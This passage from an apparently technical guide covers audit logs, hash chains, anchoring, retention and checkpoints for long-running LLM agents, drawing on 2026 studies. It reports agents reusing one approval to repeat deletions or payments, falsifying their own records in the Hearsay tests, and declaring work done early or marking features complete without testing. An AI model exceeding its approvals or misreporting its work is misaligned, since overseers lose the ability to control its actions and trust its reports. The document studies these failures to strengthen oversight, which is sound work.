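In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran no agents, but replayed recorded runs from three collections used to test agent security through a program that checks rules about the order of events. A typical rule required approval before a destructive action. Similar rules covered payments, sending data out, disabling protections and changing settings.

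In AgentDojo, the largest collection, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3% (95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). In the banking tasks, where legitimate payments are common, they flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs.

The rules were reasonable, but the logs lacked the information needed to apply them. Approvals appeared in none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 of the 483 runs in the second collection, and 2 of the 571 records in the third. If a log never contains approvals, the rule "no deletion without approval" flags every deletion, including permitted ones. None of the collections had real timestamps either.

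These are research collections, so company logs may be better. AgentDojo's design also rules out approvals, because the user sends one message at the start and never responds. Kekatos and colleagues checked this explanation against τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which the agent must ask before it changes anything. In 52.5% of its 1,980 runs, a user gave permission before a change. The approvals appeared only in the conversation text, so the researchers had to search for phrases that grant permission. A firm can avoid that search by having the data manager confirm through a form or button that creates a separate record.

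Adding one field, the payment's recipient, let the checker flag only payments to recipients who hadn't appeared earlier in the account data. The share of harmless banking runs with false alarms for payments fell from 44% to 24%, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. That test had only 25 harmless runs, but in a pooled set of 700, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

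The new field is useful only if its source is reliable. When the researchers planted text that resembled an account entry, the checker accepted the unknown recipient in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. It accepted none once they required the entry to come from a lookup the agent had made. This is another reason for the harness to record which tool call produced each piece of information.

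Timestamps matter more as runs get longer. Kekatos and colleagues demonstrated this on logs they wrote themselves, using a rule that consent to export data lasts 24 hours. The same export was allowed 12 hours after consent and was a violation after 48. A reviewer couldn't distinguish the two cases from a log that contains only the order of events, because consent comes first in both.

### Counting how often an approval is used

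Even when an approval has a timestamp, an agent can use it for more actions than the person intended. Suppose the data manager approves deletion of the old orders table at 11:52 on Thursday, and the agent deletes it at 14:10. On Friday an engineer restores the table to look for missing rows. The agent restarts, finds the table and deletes it again, citing the same approval. Both log entries cite a genuine message that names the right table, so the auditor will see the problem only if the record also includes how many deletions the manager allowed and how many the agent has carried out.

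*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan et al., 2026) describes an agent with permission to transfer $500 once. The transfer succeeds, but the confirmation never reaches the agent. The agent asks again, and the system issues a new single-use token, a digital permit for one action. The money is then transferred a second time, even though each token is used only once.

In 10,152 simulations with three families of models and 282 high-risk actions, agents requested an equivalent action in 39.8% of cases after an uncertain result. The rate was 58% when the acknowledgement was lost, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a handover or restart. Long runs have more of these interruptions, so an agent has more opportunities to use an approval twice.

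Their remedy is to attach the limit to the approval itself. The approval record contains the exact action, the person's confirmation, the number of permitted uses and an expiry time. Each use goes through three stages:

1. *Issued*: the approval is available.
2. *Prepared*: the harness has reserved one use and is about to call the tool.
3. *Committed*: the tool has confirmed the result.

If the harness crashes between the second and third stages, the record shows that an attempt may have succeeded. The harness then retries with the same reference number, and a tool that can recognise the number returns the earlier result without repeating the action. If the tool can't recognise the number, the harness can still limit how many attempts it approves but can't guarantee that a retry won't repeat the action.

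The count has to survive restarts and rollbacks, so it should be stored outside both the model's context and any state that a rollback restores. The harness also has to recognise the same action when the agent words the request differently. With rules written for each tool, the harness missed equivalent requests in 0.9% of test cases, down from 13.9%.

### What OpenTelemetry covers

Most teams won't build a logging system from scratch, and OpenTelemetry is an obvious starting point. Its basic unit is the *span*, a timed record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines common names for what a span can contain, so different tools can read each other's records. The version published before June 2026 covers creating and running an agent, calling a model, retrieving documents and using a tool. Its fields include the agent's name and version,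 the conversation, the requested and responding models, errors, and token counts.

Standard instrumentation makes recording the instructions and messages optional. A firm that keeps the default settings may end the week with the duration and token count of all 4,000 calls but none of the text.

The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and still had "Development" status and no official release by 21 August. They now include operations for memory, planning and workflows, so they cover more transfers than before. Firms should record which version they used, because field names may change before an audit.

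OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions lack much of what an auditor needs to check whether an action was permitted. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, an unsigned commentary, points out that they have no field for a person's approval or for linking an approval to an action. Shah and Kathrotia add that current tracing formats leave out trust labels, what a compaction changed, the sources of merged memories and how many times an approval has been used. OpenTelemetry allows custom fields, so a team can use it to carry the records and add the missing fields itself.

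### How much data a week produces

Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, with all eight kinds of transfer weighted equally. The migration's 8,000 transfers are mainly observations (421 bytes each) and actions (711 bytes each), so they would probably produce about 4.5 MB, roughly the size of one phone photo. A context record for each of the 4,000 calls would bring the total to about 6.5 MB.

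Full texts take up more space, and how much depends on how the harness stores them. If the context fills to 200,000 tokens before each compaction, it holds about 100,000 on average. At four bytes per token, saving the complete input of all 4,000 calls takes about 1.6 GB. But almost all of each input repeats the previous one, and the whole week contains at most about 1.4 million tokens of different text. The harness can rebuild every input exactly if it stores each passage once, which takes less than 6 MB, and records which passages it added or removed for each call.

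Screenshots need much more storage. If the agent used a graphical interface and received a 500 KB image after each action, a week of images would take up about 2 GB. The harness can't retake them later because the screen will have changed. Shah and Kathrotia suggest saving only the relevant part of an image, or only what changed since the last one.

### Logging everything or logging selectively

In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue against logging everything. They describe a bank whose agents check the identities and credit histories of new clients. They say that keeping every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive, and that the data is spread across companies that don't share it. They recommend choosing the level of detail by risk, so that an agent that summarises meetings gets less monitoring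 than one that checks loan applications.

Shah and Kathrotia are right that log volume becomes a problem at scale. They estimate that a million runs a day, with a thousand transfers each, would produce about half a terabyte of short records daily, not counting any full text. For a single migration, storage is a minor expense, and not knowing why a table disappeared could be a much bigger problem.

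Srikumar and Nguyen mention network monitoring, where companies may keep only one packet in a thousand. Random sampling works for estimating traffic but is poor for explaining a particular decision. Tracing the backup note took four records. If the harness had kept a random 10% of its records, the chance that all four survived would be one in 10,000. Choosing records by apparent importance is better but still risky, because a step that looks trivial on Monday, such as reading a configuration file, may turn out to matter when someone deletes a table on Thursday.

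Privacy is a better reason than storage to log selectively. The migration handles customer records, so a log of every tool result could become another copy of the customer database, with weaker protection and no plan for deleting it. Tool arguments may also contain passwords. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a shared format for agent logs should address from the start who can read the logs and how long they are kept.

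Shah and Kathrotia propose putting identifiers and hashes in the main log and keeping full text in a separate store with restricted access. They suggest hashes that use a secret key, because anyone can recover something short, such as a phone number, from an ordinary hash by trying every possibility.

A hash can't show what the text used to be. The harness should save the text of the scheduler's configuration file, since the file is small and contains no customer data. For a query that returns 50,000 customer records, the harness can save the query, the number of rows and a keyed hash.

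For most long runs, the harness should write a short record of every transfer, but save the full text of only some. It should keep the model's messages, summaries, standing instructions and approvals in full, and leave out bulk personal data and passwords. Low-risk runs can have shorter retention periods. But if a passage became part of a persistent memory, the firm needs to keep the passage for as long as the memory exists. Otherwise, an auditor won't be able to trace the memory to its source.

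### A minimum set of fields

A small team doesn't need the whole scheme to make a run reviewable. These fields would cover the Thursday deletion in the version where the data manager confirmed it:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record, run and session | Record 5,940, customer migration, session 4 |
| Time on the harness's clock | Thursday 14:10:07 |
| Who acted | Migration agent, model name and version, call 2,970 |
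| Type of transfer and tool | Action, delete table |
| Object | Old orders table |
| Inputs and their sources | List of passages in the model's input, including note 14 from Monday 09:41 |
| Standing instructions in the input | "Delete nothing until the data manager confirms" |
| Approval and use count | Data manager's message of Thursday 11:52, orders table only, use 1 of 1 |
| Result | Success |
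| State before and after | Table present, table absent |
| Decision record | D-31 |
| Full text | Pointer to the restricted store |

About half of these fields come from a twelve-field list that Kekatos and colleagues propose for research logs. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a general guide for company security chiefs, includes the model version and whether the action succeeded. The use count, the standing instructions and the decision record are there because the run is long. For other transfers, some fields will be empty and others will change slightly. In a compaction record, for example, the inputs are the old passages and the result is the summary.

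Shah and Kathrotia recommend introducing their records in four stages: actions and approvals, then labels and sources for incoming text, then compaction and merged memories, and finally recovery. For a run with several compactions, a small team should probably also save from the start each summary and the text it replaced.

The team can test its log before Monday with a short rehearsal. Someone who didn't build the harness picks one of the agent's actions and tries to work out from the log alone what the agent believed, what reason it gave and who allowed the action. If she has to ask an engineer, the log is missing a field, and the team can still add it before the real run.

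## Keeping the log complete, unaltered and available

A rehearsal can show that the log has the right fields. But when the auditor opens the log a week after the run, she also needs to know that nobody has changed the entries, that none are missing, and that the text they point to still exists.

### Where the log belongs

If the migration agent can write to its own log, a clean log is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, because the log would look just as clean if the agent had removed an entry.

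The harness should therefore write the log to a separate *append-only* store, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. The agent's tools should run under an account with no access to that store. Shah and Kathrotia also keep active approvals there, where a rollback can't affect them. The log can still miss events if the agent acts through a channel the harness doesn't log, or if something floods the log with so many events that the harness drops some.

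### A hash chain with three entries

An append-only setting is only as reliable as the people who administer it. A *hash chain* makes many changes visible even if someone gets around the setting. The harness computes each entry's hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. These hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
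| 1 | Thursday 11:52: data manager approves deletion of the old orders table | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Thursday 14:09: agent files decision record D-31 | 7c1e | b04a |
| 3 | Thursday 14:10: agent deletes the old orders table | b04a | 52f9 |

The harness builds the chain in three steps:

1. It combines the starting value 0000 with the text of entry 1 and gets 7c1e.
2. It combines 7c1e with the text of entry 2 and gets b04a.
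3. It combines b04a with the text of entry 3 and gets 52f9.

The auditor checks the log by recalculating the hashes. If someone has changed "orders" to "invoices" in entry 1, she gets a hash other than 7c1e. If someone has removed entry 2, entry 3 still lists b04a as its previous hash, but the entry before it now ends in 7c1e. Swapping entries 2 and 3 also breaks the links.

Removing entry 3 doesn't break the chain, because the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, recommends keeping the latest hash and the number of entries outside the log. If the auditor had "52f9, three entries" in her own files, she would notice that the entry recording the deletion was missing.

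She would also need that note to catch someone who controls the whole store, because they can change entry 1, recompute all three hashes and leave a consistent chain that ends in a hash other than 52f9. Computing the hashes with a secret key stops an intruder who can write to the store but doesn't have the key. The firm has the key, so it could still rewrite the chain.

### What an intact chain cannot show

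A chain protects entries after the harness has written them. It can't reveal an event the harness never logged, or an entry that was false when written.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making the coding agent Aider falsify its own record while it ran. Aider left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. Its hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

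Omissions also happen without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, accepts only one tool call per turn. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model again, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar gap affected 19 of its 28 runs with one model. The study found 33 misleading records among 365 unaltered ones, nearly all from SWE-agent. But none of the 16 agent frameworks it examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

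The researchers add a second record from a source the harness doesn't control. One part logs every request to the model and every reply, and another logs the programs that start and the files that change. The researchers then compare the two records. An item missing from the harness's record suggests an omission, and an item found only there suggests a fabrication.

This comparison, with its rules fixed in advance, exposed 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In a separate test of careful reading, the best model reader noticed only about half the alterations. It was also important to log programs as well as messages. In 11 runs, the researchers changed a failing test result before it reached either the model or the harness's record. The message log therefore contained the false result, but the program log showed in all 11 runs that the test had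 failed.

These tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so nobody has shown that the comparison stays this accurate over a week. The comparison also depends on whoever runs the second record being honest.

The migration already has a cheaper second record, because every deletion goes through the old database's server, which can keep its own log. If the harness logged 30 deletions and the server logged 31, the auditor knows what to look for. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, turns this into a rule for claims such as "the data manager approved every deletion":

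- One deletion that broke the rule contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. To show that an approval never existed, the auditor needs a complete approval log.
- The claim has support only if an independent record covers every deletion in the period and each one has a valid approval.
- Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record.

In a teaching case Zhao invented, a firm loses an hour of approval logs while moving its storage, so it can't establish whether its agent had permission to send an email.

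### Merkle trees and outside anchors

Whoever controls the log store can rewrite it undetected unless someone outside holds a hash of its entries. Sending an outsider the hash of every entry would be tedious, but a *Merkle tree* reduces a whole batch of entries to a single hash.

For a batch of four entries, the harness hashes each one to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It combines h1 and h2 into h12, and h3 and h4 into h34. It then combines h12 and h34 into a hash called the *root*. To prove that entry 3 belongs to the batch, the firm gives the auditor entry 3, h4 and h12. She computes h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, and combines that with h12. If the result matches the root, entry 3 belongs to the batch.

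She doesn't need to see the other three entries, which is useful when they contain customer data. The proof also stays short as the batch grows, because each level of the tree halves the number of hashes left to combine. A batch of 100 entries needs 7 extra hashes, and a batch of 8,000 needs 13.

*Anchoring* means publishing the root or giving it to an outside party. If the firm later rewrites an entry, the recomputed root won't match the anchored one. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that when an organisation runs its own append-only log, outsiders still have to trust that organisation.

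Linked hashes and Merkle trees are old ideas. *NovaFabric* (2026), which seals the records of whole agent runs, traces linked hashes to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents. It also cites Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that uses Merkle trees to track website certificates.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares the places where a firm could anchor its log. According to the paper, a hash chain on write-once storage is sufficient for internal audits. If the firm and its auditor can agree on a third party, a timestamping service or a transparency log may be simpler and cheaper than a public blockchain. A blockchain makes most sense when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on whom to trust. For the migration, sending the root to an outside auditor every evening would probably be enough.

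An anchor doesn't preserve the log itself. If the firm loses the entries, the root shows that a log existed but not what was in it.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

The Agent Flight Recorder combines these techniques. It intercepts each tool call and records the proposed action, the policy checks, any approval, the result and where the inputs came from. It leaves out the chain of thought, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. The recorder chains the entries and groups them into batches, 100 at a time in the main tests. It then combines each batch's Merkle root M with the previous anchored value R:

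R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1}),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values together. If someone removes an entire batch, the next value no longer follows from the one before. The recorder publishes each R on a public blockchain, without any of the text.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, including the last two. The table gives the percentage of attempts they detected as they added each layer:

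| Alteration | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle batches | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Delete an entry | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Reorder entries | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Keep a second version of the history | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The chain failed to detect edits and deletions only when they affected the final entry, because no later entry could reveal the change. The last row covers an operator who keeps two internally consistent logs and shows them to different people. In that case, only an anchor can show which log came first.

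The results in the middle columns are less impressive than they look. The 90% applies only to an attacker who doesn't recompute the later hashes, because one who did would have passed the chain check. Each percentage is also based on just ten attempts.

The protection adds little overhead, about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per entry. The researchers describe the full system as adding about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those figures include the 20 microseconds and 272 bytes that plain logging already took. Closing a batch takes longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder has to sign the anchor. Anchoring 100,000 entries would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. The migration's 8,000 entries would cost about 18 cents at the lower rate.

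Anchoring frequency matters more in a slow run. At the paper's assumed rate of one entry per second, a batch of 100 fills in under two minutes. The migration produces about 78 entries an hour, so the same batch takes well over an hour to fill, and until then an intruder can rewrite its entries without contradicting any anchor. The harness should close the batch and publish the value immediately after each deletion, even if the batch isn't full. Entries written after an intruder takes over the machine are unreliable however often the harness anchors.

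Nearly all the evidence comes from synthetic workloads on one computer. The researchers also replayed five real coding runs, but these contained only 38 events in total. In search tests, a query on structured fields found the one relevant policy check, while a text search returned 79 matches. But the researchers planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, so a real investigation would probably be harder. The recorder isn't designed to guarantee completeness. If an action bypasses it, no later check of the log will reveal the gap.

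### How long the evidence lasts

If a customer complains in December that her October order has disappeared, the auditor needs the text the model received, the agent's configuration and the model version, all from the time the agent handled the order. An unaltered log is little help if the text it refers to was deleted in November.

Model providers keep some of this material, but usually not for long. These are the default periods from OpenAI's data guide and from Anthropic's pages *How long do you store my organization's data?*, *API and data retention* and *Data usage*:

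| Service | Material | Default period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI Responses API | Stored responses | At least 30 days |
| OpenAI agents and conversations | Stored state | Until the customer deletes it |
| Anthropic API | Inputs and outputs | Deleted within 30 days |
| Claude Managed Agents | Session transcripts | Until the customer deletes them |
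| Claude Code on the user's computer | Plain-text transcripts | 30 days |
| Anthropic's Compliance API | Transcripts of sessions on users' computers | 6 years |

Customers can arrange for either provider to retain nothing, in which case no outside copy exists. Since June 2026, however, Anthropic has required 30-day retention for its most capable models even from those customers, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. That copy is kept to detect misuse, so customers shouldn't count on it for an audit.

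A provider's copy can be valuable because the firm can't edit it. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their outside record exactly. A firm that wants to confirm its records this way needs to fetch the copies before they expire, preferably at the end of the run.

Default settings can also delete local logs unexpectedly. In July 2026, dev.ua relayed a report from The Register about Claude Code users whose transcripts had disappeared. The program deletes old transcripts when it starts unless the user changes a setting. According to Anthropic's guide to the program's files, this clean-up leaves the agent's memory files in place, so a memory can outlast the transcript of the conversation it came from.

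The firm should archive the configuration with the log, including the rule files, tool descriptions, compaction settings and harness version. It should also record the most specific model name available. OpenAI's guide lists some models with a date, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, and others without one. A dated name identifies the version, but that version may later become unavailable, and the firm can archive the model itself only if it is open.

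### What the law requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Systems that identify people remotely by their biometrics must also log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

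Articles 19 and 26 set a minimum retention period of six months for logs. Article 19 covers providers, who develop a system or put it on the market. Article 26(6) covers deployers, the organisations that use it, as the software vendor Grepture explains. Thirty-day defaults are much too short, so a firm with a high-risk agent needs to keep its own copies or set a longer retention period.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system on the market before 2 December 2027 is covered only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards.

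Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on what it does, not how long it runs. In *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the law firm Cuatrecasas lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields in Annex III. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably fall under the Act even if it finished in an afternoon, while one that only moves customer records between databases probably wouldn't.

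Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection, so a firm might satisfy its wording with a log that is weak evidence in a dispute.

Draft standards go further in some respects. Zhao reviews several that were current in September 2026. One from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, states that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident", but it is unfinished and creates no legal duty. Its minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine the action's effect, such as an email's recipient. OWASP, a software security organisation, asks for those details in its guidance. A draft from NIST, the US standards agency, covers documentation of datasets and models but leaves whole AI systems for later.

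### Erasing personal data without breaking the log

EU data protection law requires firms to limit the personal data they keep and gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased. An append-only log seems to make erasure impossible. If entry 2 contained a customer's address and the firm blanked it out, the chain would fail verification.

The usual solution is to encrypt the text and chain only a hash of it. The Flight Recorder keeps the encrypted text in a separate store. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, keeps it in the same row as the chained entry. When a retention period ends, aiAuthZ clears the encrypted text, marks the entry as redacted and adds a new entry recording the redaction. The chain still verifies because the hashes never covered the encrypted text. An auditor can still confirm that the agent took an action and whether the system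 allowed it, but can no longer read the details.

Destroying an encryption key can have the same effect as deleting the text, provided that nobody can recreate the key. The Flight Recorder derives a key for each batch from a master secret, and a key for each entry from the batch key. This lets the firm show an auditor three entries out of a thousand. But deleting an entry's key doesn't erase the entry, because anyone with the batch key can derive that key again, and anyone with the master secret can derive the batch key. A firm that expects erasure requests could instead give each entry its own random key. It could then destroy one key, including any backup copies, without affecting the other entries. The keys for 8,000 entries would take up about 256 KB.

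The hash stays in the log after the text is gone. Even if the hash is keyed, anyone who holds the key can still test guesses at a short text. If the firm destroys that key as well, no one can test guesses this way, but the auditor can no longer use the hash to confirm that a surviving copy matches the original.

A court may still not accept the result as erasure. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that their system would meet that standard, and they point out that this depends partly on whether the remaining details can still be linked to a person. For example, a time, a customer number and the word "complaint" may be enough to identify someone.

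If the agent wrote a memory note based on the customer's message, erasing the message leaves the note in place. The firm also has to follow the log's source links to the note, and to any summary that repeats the same information, and erase the personal details there.

Different retention periods for different material reduce how often these conflicts arise. A firm might use a schedule like this for the migration:

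| Material | How long to keep it |
|---|---|
| Short log entries, approvals and decision records | As long as someone could reasonably dispute the work |
| Configuration and model names | The same |
| Summaries and the model's messages | One year, or longer if a memory based on them is still in use |
| Tool results containing customer data | 30 days, or only the query and a keyed hash |

The first two rows contain little customer data and are enough to answer most questions about permission. The last row contains the most customer data, and if the firm deletes it after 30 days, the auditor can't reproduce the model's exact input in December. If the firm expects late complaints about deletions, it could keep the full input for those 30 decisions longer and restrict who can read it. The firm also needs a way to suspend scheduled deletion of the relevant records as soon as a complaint arrives.

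## Saving checkpoints and handing work to the next session

An intact log shows that the agent deleted the orders table at 14:10 on Thursday, but the harness can't restart the migration from a log entry. If the agent's machine crashes at 15:00, the harness needs a *checkpoint*, a saved state from which it can resume the run. An auditor can also use a checkpoint to inspect the run as it stood when the checkpoint was saved, if it contains more than a restart requires.

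### What a checkpoint has to contain

To resume the migration from 14:09 on Thursday, just before the deletion, the harness needs six things:

| Saved state | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Migration scripts and the list of copied tables | The agent repeats work or runs an old script |
| Running processes | A background job checking the copied customer records | The check stops, and later steps wait for it |
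| Working context | The latest summary and the messages since | The agent loses track of its current step |
| Persistent memory | The notes as they stood at 14:09 | The agent gets notes from a different moment |
| Approvals | Orders table approved, approval not yet used | The agent asks again, or treats an open request as granted |
| Outside effects | Tables already deleted and emails already sent | The agent repeats them |

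The last row is only a list, because the harness can't save the outside world.

Sometimes the harness can leave out the processes. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a system that shuts down an agent's *sandbox*, the isolated environment where its commands run, and rebuilds it later. Files and history are enough for this under four conditions:

- The agent's progress and conversation are stored outside the sandbox.
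- Each action starts a new process, so no action depends on a program that an earlier one left running.
- Everything that must last is in designated folders.
- The current action and every process it started have ended, and the system has recorded the result.

If a run breaks any of these conditions, TenonAgent keeps the sandbox running.

Work that relies heavily on shell commands often fails to resume when a checkpoint restores only the conversation and files. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) interrupted an agent at a random point in each of 50 command-line tasks that it could complete. With a live model, the agent finished 28% of the tasks after they restored only the conversation and 34% after they also restored the files. Starting over always worked, but it took about one and a half times as long.

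Crab observes what each turn changes in the operating system and saves files, processes, both or neither. In its developers' main test, it recovered correctly in 100% of command-line tasks, compared with 8–13% when only the conversation was saved and 28–42% when the conversation and files were saved. More than 75% of turns changed nothing that a recovery would need, so Crab could skip most checkpoints. These tests covered crashes inside a sandbox. Crab does not save state held elsewhere, such as a table on a separate database server.

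A checkpoint that can restart a run may still be nearly useless to a reviewer. *Agent Checkpointing* describes how Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models, saves the agent's state, chosen folders and the event history so that a test lasting days can survive a crash. When the test succeeds, Inspect deletes the checkpoints unless the user has chosen to keep them. That makes sense for crash recovery, but auditors usually start work after the run has finished.

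Even if the firm keeps the checkpoints, the auditor would have to work out the agent's plan from a long list of messages. A reviewable checkpoint should add:

- the current plan
- what has changed since the previous checkpoint
- the assumptions that are still open, with the time of each one's last check
- a short note that a person can read

These additions don't make a checkpoint resumable. A manager could learn from a clear one-page report that the agent has copied half of the invoices table, but if nobody saved the script or the position where the copy stopped, the next session would have to copy the table from the beginning.

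### What one session writes for the next

A *handoff note* is a note that one session writes so that the next can continue the work. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares long-running agents to engineers who work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift.

In Anthropic's method, summarised in Public Notes' *TL;DR*, the agent uses the first session to write a script that sets up the development environment, start a progress log called claude-progress.txt, and make a first commit in Git, a program that stores successive versions of files. In later sessions, the agent can start the environment the same way, read what has happened, and compare the current files with an earlier version.

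The method responds to failures that Anthropic had seen. A second summary, also called *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, lists three:

- The agent attempted too much at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken code and no explanation.
- A later session saw that much of the work existed and declared the whole project finished.
- The agent marked features as complete without testing them from start to finish.

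A database migration could fail in the same ways. The agent might run out of context partway through copying a table, or a later session might find most of the tables in the new database and stop. The agent might also mark a table as copied because the copy command ended without an error. To prevent these failures, the agent should work on one table at a time, keep a list that includes the tables it hasn't started, and mark a table as finished only when the row counts match.

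Anthropic returned to the subject in March 2026 with a post about application development, with example runs of six and four hours, according to First AI Movers' *Harness Design Is Becoming the Real Moat in AI Agents*. Agents still lost track of the goal or finished early as the context filled up, and they rated their own work too highly, according to the summary *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*. An agent's statement that a table is "done" is therefore weak evidence, so the harness should enter the test results in the note.

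Some of these problems depend on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it approached its context limit, so Anthropic made its harness clear the context and start afresh. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites this as an example of how assumptions built into a harness can become outdated as models improve. A firm that changes models should test whether it still needs such resets. It should keep the notes either way, because reviewers need them too.

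Suppose session 4 of the migration ends at 18:00 on Thursday, with the invoices table partly copied. A bad note might read:

> The migration is going well and the first tables are in the new database. The data manager approved the deletion, so the old orders table is gone. Next, finish the invoices and clean up the remaining old tables.

This note could lead the next session to delete tables without permission, even though nothing in it is plainly false. It leaves out that the approval covered only the orders table, and "clean up" omits the deletion rule. It also doesn't list which tables are finished or where the invoices copy stopped.

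A good note takes slightly longer to read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Written | Thursday 18:00, end of session 4 |
| Task | Move the customer records to the new database by Friday |
| Standing instruction | "Delete nothing until the data manager confirms" |
| Finished and checked | Customers and orders: row counts match. Old orders table deleted at 14:10 (D-31). |
| In progress | Invoices: 3.1 of 4.8 million rows copied. Copy job stopped. Nothing checked yet. |
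| Not started | Payments, addresses |
| Approvals | Orders table only, already used. Invoices: requested at 17:20, no reply. |
| Outside effects | Email to the data manager at 17:20. Do not send it again. |
| Open assumptions | Backups run nightly (last checked Monday 09:40) |
| Changed since last checkpoint | Payments now come after invoices, because a report needs the old payments table until Friday noon |
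| Next step | Continue the invoices copy from the last saved row, then compare row counts |

As with a decision record, the harness should fill in whatever it can establish itself and leave the agent to write the plan and the next step. The entry about backups is still wrong, but its date gives the next session a reason to check the schedule before anyone deletes the old invoices table. The note can also omit things, as a compaction summary can, so the harness should store it with a pointer to the full log.

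### What rollback leaves behind

Suppose the firm decides on Friday morning that deleting the orders table was a mistake, and rewinds the agent's conversation to 14:05 on Thursday. The table is still gone, and the email the agent sent at 17:20 is still in the data manager's inbox. But the model now receives a history in which the table exists and the email was never sent.

Many rollback tools restore only the agent's logical state. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that LangGraph and LangChain, two popular frameworks for building agents, save this state, and that restoring it can't undo changes that commands made to the computer.

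Restoring files is also difficult. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) rolled back failed agent steps in 15 trials and checked whether the task could continue. With Git's ordinary restore and reset commands, a median of 73 file differences remained and none of the tasks could continue. Git doesn't restore files it hasn't been told to track. Adding a clean-up command allowed 12 of the 15 tasks to continue, but Git didn't restore the necessary file permissions in the other three. Cordon makes its changes in a separate copy and discards the copy if the step fails. It left no differences, and all 15 tasks could continue. Because the trials repeated five scripted failures, they are better evidence of which gaps exist than of how often they occur.

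If an agent's conversation and files are restored to different moments, the agent may do worse than if it hadn't rewound at all. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen et al., 2026) let agents return to an earlier checkpoint when they got stuck on one of 82 engineering tasks. Agents running on GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks without rewinding, 87.8% when AgentRewind restored both the conversation and the files, and 43.9% when it restored only the conversation.

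One of their tasks shows why restoring both helps. The agent had to repair a software library and leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged, but it ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote them. An agent that carried on from there made new damaged files, which didn't match the originals. An agent that started over got the originals back but lost its repairs and failed 26 times. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before it ran the program, so it had both the repairs and the original files.

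The improvement might be smaller in a real migration. After each failed submission, the test environment reported the first unmet requirement, and few firms have such a complete automatic check. On another set of tasks, AgentRewind raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

AgentRewind also adds a summary of the abandoned attempt to the restored conversation. This helps the agent avoid repeating a mistake, but the model's input then differs from what it was at the checkpoint. The log needs to include the summary and keep the abandoned attempt, or an auditor won't understand why the agent chose differently.

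Persistent memory needs its own rollback mechanism. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a copy of the whole memory after every write. To test it, the researchers let models read long conversations to the end, rolled the memory back, and asked questions that the models should answer as if the later messages didn't exist. Llama-3.1-8B's answers after the rollback scored 36.1% for overlap with the correct ones, compared with 2.3% when the researchers only told the model to ignore later information.

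ChronoMem also accepts requests in ordinary language, such as "go back to before the Paris trip", but on these conversations it picked exactly the right version only 20.5% of the time. The harness should therefore store the memory's version number in each checkpoint and restore by number. A rollback removes the later versions. An auditor may need them to check what the agent's memory contained before the rollback, so the firm should copy them elsewhere before rolling back.

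### Messages already sent and state on the model's server

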